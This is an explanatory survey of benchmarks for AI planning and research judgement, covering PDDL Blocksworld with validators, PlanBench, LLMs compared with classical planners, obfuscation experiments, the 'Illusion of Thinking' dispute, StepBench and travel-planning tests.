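Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons where, after discussion, a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the discussion agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The benchmark compares the models with this human figure, which applies only to fairly clear cases.

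The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

Some of the errors came from judging by the wrong standard. Both researchers and models were instructed not to focus on how well each proposal answered its research question, but the models often did when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

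The researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard too. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experienced researchers' fairly quick judgements, and can't show which projects would have succeeded.

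Baig and colleagues thought that future models could close the gap. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score slightly below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model's judgement is worse than guessing. But all three models scored well below the researchers' 77%.

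## Can models produce plans that work?

A program can check whether a plan works if the problem is fully specified, whereas nobody can say in advance which of two research proposals will succeed. Researchers in automated planning write fully specified problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem states every relevant fact, so unlike Ask2Decide, it tests planning without also testing whether the model asks for missing information.

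### Three blocks and a checker

The most common test problem is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear (nothing is on top of them) and the hand is empty. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. This is the PDDL for stacking block x on block y:

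```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The hand must be holding x, and y must be clear. Afterwards x is on y, the hand is empty and y is no longer clear. The other actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, and unstacking it from another block. This plan reaches the goal:

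| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
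| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and B is on C |

A program called a validator checks the plan. Starting from the initial state, it checks that each action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects, and then checks whether the final state meets the goal. A plan that began by picking up A would fail at the first step, because C is on top of it. The validator doesn't need an answer key, so it accepts any plan that works.

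A valid plan may be longer than necessary. After step 2, a planner could stack A on B, since the goal requires it, but it would then have to take A off to move B, making the plan ten actions long instead of six. Finding any valid plan is called satisficing planning, and finding one that uses the fewest actions or the least resources is called optimal planning. Satisficing is easy in Blocksworld because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up.

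### From PlanBench to o1

In *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), GPT-4 saw one solved example and then produced valid plans for 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems (34.3%). The benchmark also has obfuscated versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the objects, facts and actions. These are identical to the original problems for a classical planner (an ordinary search program, not a language model), but a language model can no longer draw on what it has read about blocks.

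*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that GPT-4, without a solved example in the prompt, solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of 600 in which the names were disguised. When the prompt included a translation of the disguised names, it still solved only 10% of those problems.

The reasoning model o1-preview did far better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. The random-string problems also used a different prompt format, so the names may not explain all of the further drop. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found a similar fall on delivery problems with trucks and aeroplanes, from 94% to 52%.

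The 600 problems have only three to five blocks. On 110 problems with six to 20 blocks and ordinary names, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Running it cost about $42 per 100 problems. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 small problems on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

Kambhampati, who worked on all three studies, had proposed pairing a language model with an external checker. The model suggests a plan, the checker tests it, and the model tries again if the plan fails. Unlike intrinsic self-correction, this loop gives the model reliable outside feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such systems solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the delivery problems. The checker guarantees that every plan the system releases is valid, but the model may never suggest a valid one.

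### Language models against competition winners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

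Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's satisficing track, solved 234. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings, which doesn't affect classical planners. The table shows the number of tasks solved in each domain, out of 45.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
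|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
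| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total (of 360)** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini's lead depends on which domains are tested. It was well ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. It was behind in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport, and solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu. Classical planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the study's three in each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Still, the results overturn the earlier finding that language models can't solve even small planning problems reliably.

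Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks (5.7%) when random names replaced the ordinary ones, and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer (25.9%). Some of Gemini's change may be chance, since it solved four more Transport tasks with the random names.

Gemini's written working also showed that the disguise sometimes failed. The model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, such as boxes being pushed around a grid, and could then have used what it had learned about those problems in training. But recognition can't explain the whole result, because the number of tasks Gemini solved fell by only seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't.

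The models used far more computing power than the planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and often finishes within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, another model in the study, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Why another renaming experiment found a larger drop

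In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported a much larger effect of renaming. They replaced a growing share of the fact and action names in 40 small Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model from 2024. The researchers limited its output to 2,048 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could write about 30 times as much. A model that can't rely on familiar names has to track the state step by step, which takes more tokens. The short limit may have made the renamed problems harder, although the study didn't test this.

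The type of model probably matters more than the disguise. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced the names of objects and used much larger problems, yet Gemini solved only 5.7% fewer problems after the renaming. Qwen solved 41% fewer, as did DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, so being able to reason before answering isn't enough by itself to prevent a large drop.

Because there were only 40 problems, Qwen's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80% with the ordinary names and from 26% to 55% with all names replaced. The drop is good evidence that the names affected this model's performance, but it doesn't support general claims about language models in late 2026.

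### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The design of a test can also lower a model's score. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, which they made gradually larger. They reported that the models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had a fundamental limit.

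One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write, which gives these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
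|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

Even a model that could solve the puzzle couldn't write out the solution for 13 or more disks within 64,000 tokens. But most models' accuracy had already collapsed before nine disks, so the limit doesn't explain where the failures began. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

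Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. The program is a standard exercise that models could know from training, so writing it doesn't show that they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake.

The most serious fault was in the river-crossing puzzle, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The test included such cases and marked every model wrong, even though the only right answer was that the crossing is impossible.

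Another fault was that the Blocksworld prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, while the grader accepted any valid plan. Lawsen points out that a near-shortest plan is quick to compute in Blocksworld, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large problems. A model that followed the instruction was therefore attempting a harder task than the one the researchers scored.

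Lawsen's comment is a weak source. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and the technology news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen intended it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. The objection about impossible puzzles doesn't depend on the comment's quality, because anyone can check whether the puzzles have solutions. The researchers would have found both the impossible crossings and the overlong answers if they had first run a solver on every puzzle and measured the length of its solution.

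### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether plans were valid, and they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, reached a more favourable conclusion about language models. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan follows from a formula:

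shortest plan = 2 × (blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

The targets are the blocks that belong in the final tower. The hand has to move every block above a target to the table, then pick up and stack every target except the bottom one. Each block moved takes two actions. In the smallest problem of one set, the model has to put one block on another. Seven blocks are stacked on the first and three on the second, so the shortest plan moves ten blocks to the table and stacks one target, which takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

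The paper's abstract describes the model as tracking the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". The detailed results are less impressive:

| Set of problems | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towers, height and targets all increase | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| More and more towers, one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Taller and taller towers, one target | 48 | 13 | 13 |
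| More and more towers, two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the first three sets, 38 of the 43 valid plans were the shortest possible, so the abstract is roughly right about the problems that Gemini solved. But Gemini solved only about a third of the problems, partly because the researchers kept making them larger until it failed. The hardest problems need over 1,000 actions.

In the first three sets, clearing each target and then stacking the targets in order always gives the shortest plan, so the model doesn't have to search for one. It does have to trace which blocks cover which and keep track of its place. With two targets in each tower, the same method wastes actions, because the hand could move some targets directly onto the new tower instead of setting them down first. Gemini usually missed this shortcut. Its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary, and only five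 of 50 were the shortest possible.

Bohnet and colleagues also report that Gemini outperformed classical planners, but they gave those planners only 60 seconds per problem. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. Bohnet's result is therefore weak evidence about what classical planners can do.

An optimal planner also proves that no shorter plan exists, which a model's answer can't do. The planner can guarantee this if it searches with an admissible heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by language models with proofs that they are admissible, so the planner can use these heuristics and keep its guarantee.

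### Planning one action at a time

The models in these studies wrote a complete plan in advance, while agents usually act as they go. Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al. (2026) compared the two approaches in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described 50 planning tasks in plain English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version of the task. An agent could look at the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt.

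All four models did worse when they acted step by step than when they wrote the whole plan first, even though an agent acting step by step could also read the whole task, write a complete plan and then carry it out. GPT-4o solved at best 77.5% of the solvable tasks with the whole plan written first, and 40.0% step by step. Agents looked at the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to look when unsure. About two-thirds of attempts on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

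Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each action in advance, only reduced the share of attempts ended by impossible actions from 67% to 66%. The critic had only the information the agent already had and couldn't check the state directly. All four models were older and had no reasoning training, so newer agents may plan ahead more.

### When no plan exists

Some problems have no solution even when every fact is known. If three drivers can't make twenty deliveries within their legal hours, the agent should report this rather than produce a schedule that breaks the law. Asking a question won't help unless the wholesaler is willing to change the task.

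In Blocksworld, a goal with A on B, B on C and C on A is impossible. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a program can prove this by checking them all. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of their small problems impossible by adding one condition to the goal. o1-preview identified 27% of them as impossible. For another 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the other 54% it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. With random names, it identified 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

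Ten of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tasks were also impossible. In one, they had removed the only truck in the city where a package had to be delivered. Across all models and methods, the systems recognised that the task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Of the 22 correct answers from systems that planned in advance, 13 came from a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. The systems called a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts. Their errors came mainly from hardly ever considering that no plan might exist, rather than from weighing the two possibilities badly.

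Both results come from old models, so they may understate what the reasoning models of late 2026 can do. Those models' better scores on solvable problems don't show that they are also better at recognising impossible ones. A model can find a valid plan by following one promising route, but showing that a problem is impossible requires ruling out every route or finding a contradiction in the goal. Training can help models detect unsolvable problems more generally. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on solvable and unsolvable questions from several fields, and report that it detected more than 85% of the unsolvable ones.

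### Letting a planner do the search

In Kambhampati's loop, the language model still has to come up with the plan. Alternatively, the model can translate the request into PDDL and let a classical planner find the plan. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. If the PDDL contains errors, the system sends the error messages back to the model, which has up to four rounds to produce and repair it. The table compares the system with the same models planning alone on four sets of PlanBench problems.

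| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, obfuscated | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, obfuscated | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no difference to Gemini's, which had almost no room to improve. The exact figures are less certain than they would be with a validator, because a language model graded the plans by comparing them with reference answers and could have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. When the researchers regraded GPT-5.4's results, some scores varied by up to ten points, far less than the gains.

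The extra translation step can also make results worse. On hard Sokoban puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and only 20% with the planner. Long problems are especially hard to translate, because a short request such as "deliver one parcel to each of 500 houses" may need thousands of lines of PDDL. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) reports that the best models handled even very large problems of this kind when they wrote a program to generate those lines.

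The planner's guarantee covers only the problem as the model wrote it. If the model leaves out the fact that only one of the wholesaler's vans is refrigerated, the planner may put the fish in an unrefrigerated van. A validator that uses the same PDDL will accept the schedule. Someone who knows the business has to check the translation, or the system has to test the plan against a description that the model didn't write.

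## Is planning one ability, and does it extend to everyday goals?

Scheduling three drivers requires knowing what each driver can do next, what each stop changes, and what will still be possible later, such as whether the refrigerated van can reach the restaurant after five if it goes across town first. A score for whole plans doesn't show which kind of knowledge an agent lacks.

ACPBench-Hard tests them separately, with 1,040 questions about planning problems in PDDL. It has eight subtasks of 130 questions each:

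- **Applicability:** which actions are possible now
- **Progression:** what an action changes
- **Validation:** whether a plan works
- **Next action:** which action leads towards the goal
- **Justification:** which actions in a plan are unnecessary
- **Reachability:** which facts can ever become true
- **Action reachability:** which actions can ever become possible
- **Landmarks:** which facts must become true at some point in every plan

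*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether planning is one ability or several. It uses results from tasks in which the models write their own answers and a program checks them.

### Two abilities multiplied

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. If planning is one ability, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

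P(right) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The version that Huang and colleagues favour has two abilities and multiplies their chances:

P(right) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model is 2 points above a question's difficulty on the first ability and 1 point below it on the second. Its chance of a right answer is 0.88 × 0.27, or 24%. Raising the first ability by 2 points increases this chance to only 26%, because the second ability still limits it, whereas raising the second by 2 points increases it to 64%.

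The first ability mattered most for the applicability, progression and validation tasks, which concern single actions and their immediate effects. The second mattered most for the reachability, action reachability and landmarks tasks, which concern everything that could happen from a given state. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored much higher on the first ability but hardly any higher on the second. Reasoning at length also raised scores on the first but slightly lowered them on the second.

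The statistical case for two abilities is weaker than the paper suggests. On answers held back from the analysis, the one-ability formula predicted 84.7% correctly and the two-ability product 86.1%. Huang and colleagues also used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, that penalise a formula for each extra parameter. Both favoured the product, but BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and the published figures imply a sample size of nine. BIC would have favoured a single ability with a sample size of ten or more, and the study had about 30 combinations of language model and working method.

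An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B gives better evidence. When the researchers gave the model a complete list of what was reachable, its score on the reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. A misleading list lowered its score, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or listed the states incorrectly. The model could use such a list better than it could make one. But the complete list barely changed the results for landmarks (53.8% to 52.3%) or action reachability (6.9% to 10.0%), so a missing list doesn't explain all the difficulty.

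The study tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest models may not have the same weakness, since Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on competition problems. If they do, the weakness would matter most for recognising problems that have no solution.

### Scoring a plan without a formal checker

Most everyday goals have no PDDL description, so researchers have to score plans in other ways. They can measure how much a plan overlaps with a reference plan, look for missing, wrong or misordered steps, check a list of constraints, use another model to judge the plan, or have someone carry it out.

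For example, a model might be asked to plan how to make cake flour from ordinary flour. The reference plan is to measure a cup of flour, remove two tablespoons, replace them with cornstarch, and sift the mixture five times. A shorter plan that works equally well is to put two tablespoons of cornstarch in the cup, fill the rest with flour, and sift. Each method of judging plans could reject a good plan like this or accept a bad one.

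| Method | How it can reject a good plan | How it can accept a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference | The short plan shares few words with the reference. | A copy of the reference without the cornstarch step still has three of its four steps. |
| Missing, wrong or misordered steps | The cornstarch goes in before the flour. | The steps are all there, but one has the wrong quantity and the checker compares only actions. |
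| Constraint checks | A rule requires "cornstarch", and the plan uses the British name, "cornflour". | The plan includes cornstarch and sifting, but sifts before adding the cornstarch. |
| Judgement by another model | The judge insists on sifting five times. | The judge likes the careful sifting instructions and overlooks the missing cornstarch. |
| Success in execution | The oven is too cool and the cake sinks. | The cook knows the recipe and adds the missing cornstarch. |

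The request comes from StepBench, a benchmark for which Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (*STEPBENCH*, 2026) collected 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow. Llama 3.1 8B's plan called for sifting the flour repeatedly but left out the cornstarch. The benchmark's judge, a small language model, correctly rejected the plan. The judge looks only for critical failures, meaning faults that would stop the user from reaching the goal, so it can accept a plan that differs harmlessly from the reference.

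### Finding faults in everyday procedures

StepBench, published in October 2026, also has five narrower tasks. In the four that need no judge, a model chooses the last step of a procedure from four options, chooses a missing step in the same way, finds a step that researchers replaced with one from another procedure, or puts shuffled steps back in order. In the fifth, it writes the next step. The table shows some of the results.

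| Model | Chose the missing step | Found the wrong step | Restored the order | Whole plans judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.6% | 66.5% | 63.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2% | 71.1% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| Command A | 59.1% | 61.2% | 44.3% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 56.9% | 45.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2% | 49.7% | 38.0% | 11.2% |

Command A and Qwen3 14B wrote valid plans about equally often, but Qwen did no better than guessing when it had to choose a missing step. Even GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find the wrong step in a third of the procedures, although the judge nearly always accepted the plans it wrote. An agent that writes good plans may therefore be poor at reviewing someone else's.

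Restoring the order of steps looks hardest, partly because only one order counts as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol restored 86.8% of the two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Some of its orders that were marked wrong would work, as the cake flour example shows. The references also contain mistakes. When people reviewed a sample of 200, a majority judged only 81.5% correct.

Across the 14 model configurations, the ability to restore the order correlated closely with the share of valid plans (rank correlation 0.96). Rahmani and colleagues suggest using the narrower tasks as a low-effort indicator of planning quality. That may work for ranking models, but stronger models tend to do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that ordering skill produces good plans.

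The scores for whole plans are less certain. When checked against human judgement, the judge accepted 84.8% of sound plans and rejected 80.2% of faulty ones. At those rates, a model that wrote only sound plans would score about 85%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. The judge must therefore have different error rates on that model's plans, and the true share of sound plans is unknown.

To test for memorisation, the researchers added 214 procedures published in 2026. Scores for finding wrong steps hardly changed, but the share of valid whole plans fell by an average of 16.2 points, even after adjusting for subject and length. Memorisation could explain part of that drop, as could other differences between the two sets.

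### Whole plans, next steps and unreliable tools

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 cases. In some cases, the model writes a whole plan and chooses the tools for it. In others, it sees a partly completed task, with the results so far, and predicts the next one to three actions. The benchmark also includes 400 impossible tasks, which the model should refuse. A language model judges the plans against references.

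| Model | Correct whole plans | Correct next steps | Refused: contradiction | Refused: missing information | Refused: tool removed | Refused: missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

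Every model did better at predicting the next steps. This doesn't necessarily contradict Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' finding that agents did worse when they acted step by step, because those agents had to complete the whole task. An agent that gets each action right 80% of the time will get five in a row right only 33% of the time. Sun and colleagues supply the earlier steps, so a model's mistakes don't affect its later predictions.

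GPT-4o was far worse than GPT-5 at planning but refused contradictory tasks about as often, so recognising a contradiction is evidently a different skill from writing a plan. Most models were worse at recognising missing information than contradictions, as in HiL-Bench.

Adding two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones also lowered scores, especially on whole plans. GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its next-step score fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 79.3% to 67.0% on whole plans and by about one point on next steps. A model writing a whole plan has more chances to choose a wrong tool, and it gets no results that might expose the mistake.

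In another 300 cases, a tool had failed and a substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 76.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 44.3%, and in 24.3% it tried the broken tool again. All these models are about a year old or older, so the results are better evidence of which conditions make planning hard than of how well the best agents of December 2026 plan.

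### Planning from pictures

A robot's planner has to work out the situation from its camera images. In October 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *PLAN-BENCH* with 699 questions about images. The benchmark is unrelated to the 2022 PlanBench. Its 16 subtasks fall into three groups: understanding space, following events over time, and planning several steps. The models only write answers, so a robot's mistakes in carrying out a plan can't lower the score.

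| Model | Space | Time | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% | 46.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of these five in planning, although it had matched the best classical planners on PDDL problems. Planning well from a complete written description evidently doesn't guarantee planning well from pictures. Results also varied widely between planning subtasks. Kimi K3 answered 93.3% of the questions about limited capacity correctly but only 10.0% of those about rearranging objects, where the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.0%.

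Ten of the 28 models could work with or without extended reasoning. Turning it on raised their planning scores by an average of 31.1 points and their spatial understanding scores by 15.2. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning helps with some parts of planning more than others, although the two studies divide the skills differently.

The benchmark separates planning from execution but not from perception. A model may plan badly because it has mistaken a reflection for a real object. Describing the same scene fully in words would show how much of the difficulty comes from seeing and how much from planning.

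### Travel planning since 2024

*TravelPlanner* (2024) was an early attempt to test planning for an everyday goal. It contains 1,225 travel requests. A plan passes only if it satisfies every constraint, including common-sense requirements and the traveller's own conditions, such as a budget. *TravelPlanner* reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 0.6% of the tasks.

That figure is now out of date. *TriFlow* (December 2025) reported a 91.1% pass rate on the benchmark's 180 validation tasks. It used GPT-4o, already an old model, so most of the improvement came from the system around the model. The system gathers the options, plans the trip, and then revises the plan up to eight times.

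Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, show how much such a system matters. A simple agent running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 7.2% of the tasks. The same model passed 61.7% when it worked through the constraints one at a time and checked each result before continuing. GPT-4o reached 65.6% with the same method. However, the software did part of the planning, because it removed options that broke the budget or other constraints before the model chose.

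The simple agent's low score also partly reflects the all-or-nothing rule. It satisfied 78.6% of the common-sense constraints, but only 16.1% of its plans satisfied all of them. If a plan had a 78.6% chance of satisfying each of the eight kinds of constraint independently, it would satisfy all eight about 15% of the time. Plans can therefore be mostly right even when the pass rate is very low, though a single failure, such as having no hotel on the third night, would still be a problem for the traveller.

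Researchers still use the benchmark, often with old models. For example, *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, published in November 2026, compares its system with GPT-4o. These results show what a good harness can add, but not how well the leading models of late 2026 plan a trip on their own.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also criticises how *TravelPlanner* scores plans. GPT-4-Turbo converts each free-form plan into a fixed format before scripts check it, so a conversion error could change the result. *TREK*'s own benchmark, from July 2026, has 800 tasks and scores plans using only rules. GPT-5.6 produced a fully satisfactory plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median of the 15 models was 6.6%. On the 267 impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 refused and gave the right reason 97.0% of the time.

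The high refusal rate is consistent with the poor results on impossible PDDL problems. In TREK, a task is impossible because a named hotel, attraction or type of car doesn't exist, there is no direct flight, or the budget is too small. An agent can often discover this with a search or simple arithmetic, without ruling out every possible sequence of actions.

GPT-5.6 was weakest at meeting needs that the traveller hadn't stated. For example, a request may mention that the traveller is elderly, and the agent has to infer which facilities to look for. GPT-5.6 met all such needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. The test uses a fixed table to determine which facilities each type of traveller needs, so a plan that would suit a particular traveller could still fail. The agents also couldn't ask the traveller, whereas a human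 travel agent could probably find out with one question. The result therefore measures how well the agents guess people's needs as well as how well they plan.

### Does the agent follow its plan?

A written plan is a useful guide to what an agent will do only if the agent follows it. Sun and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, in which agents act through tools. Three models carried out each task without a written plan, with their own plan, and with that plan revised after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro, which was told not to give away the answer. The table shows the results on τ²-bench, where the maximum reward is 1.

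| Model | Reward without a plan | Reward with first plan | Reward with revised plan | First plans judged correct | Revised plans judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% | 83.5% |

The revised plans led to higher rewards for all three models and to better results on ToolSandbox. Since only the plan had changed, the agents must have used it to some extent. But rewards rose much less than plan quality did.

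The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how loosely the judge's verdicts on plans are connected to rewards. The maximum reward per task is 1, and the judge accepted 43.0% of the first plans, so tasks with accepted plans contributed at most 0.43 to the average reward of 0.62. At least 0.19 came from tasks with rejected plans. After revision, the judge rejected only 16.5% of the plans, but the average reward was still 0.31 below the maximum. Rejected plans can account for at most 0.165 of that shortfall, so at least 0.145 came from tasks with accepted plans. Some of these mismatches may be the judge's mistakes. Others are consistent with agents repairing bad plans as they go and carrying out good ones badly.

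Completing a task is weak evidence that an agent planned ahead, because it may have succeeded by trial and error. Suppose an agent assigns a wholesaler's deliveries to vans, and the fish needs a refrigerated one. If the drivers can return to the depot at any time, the agent could assign the fish to the wrong van, notice the problem and move it. If the vans leave at dawn and can't come back, the agent has to think of refrigeration before loading, so success is better evidence of foresight. Even then, the agent may be repeating a familiar routine.

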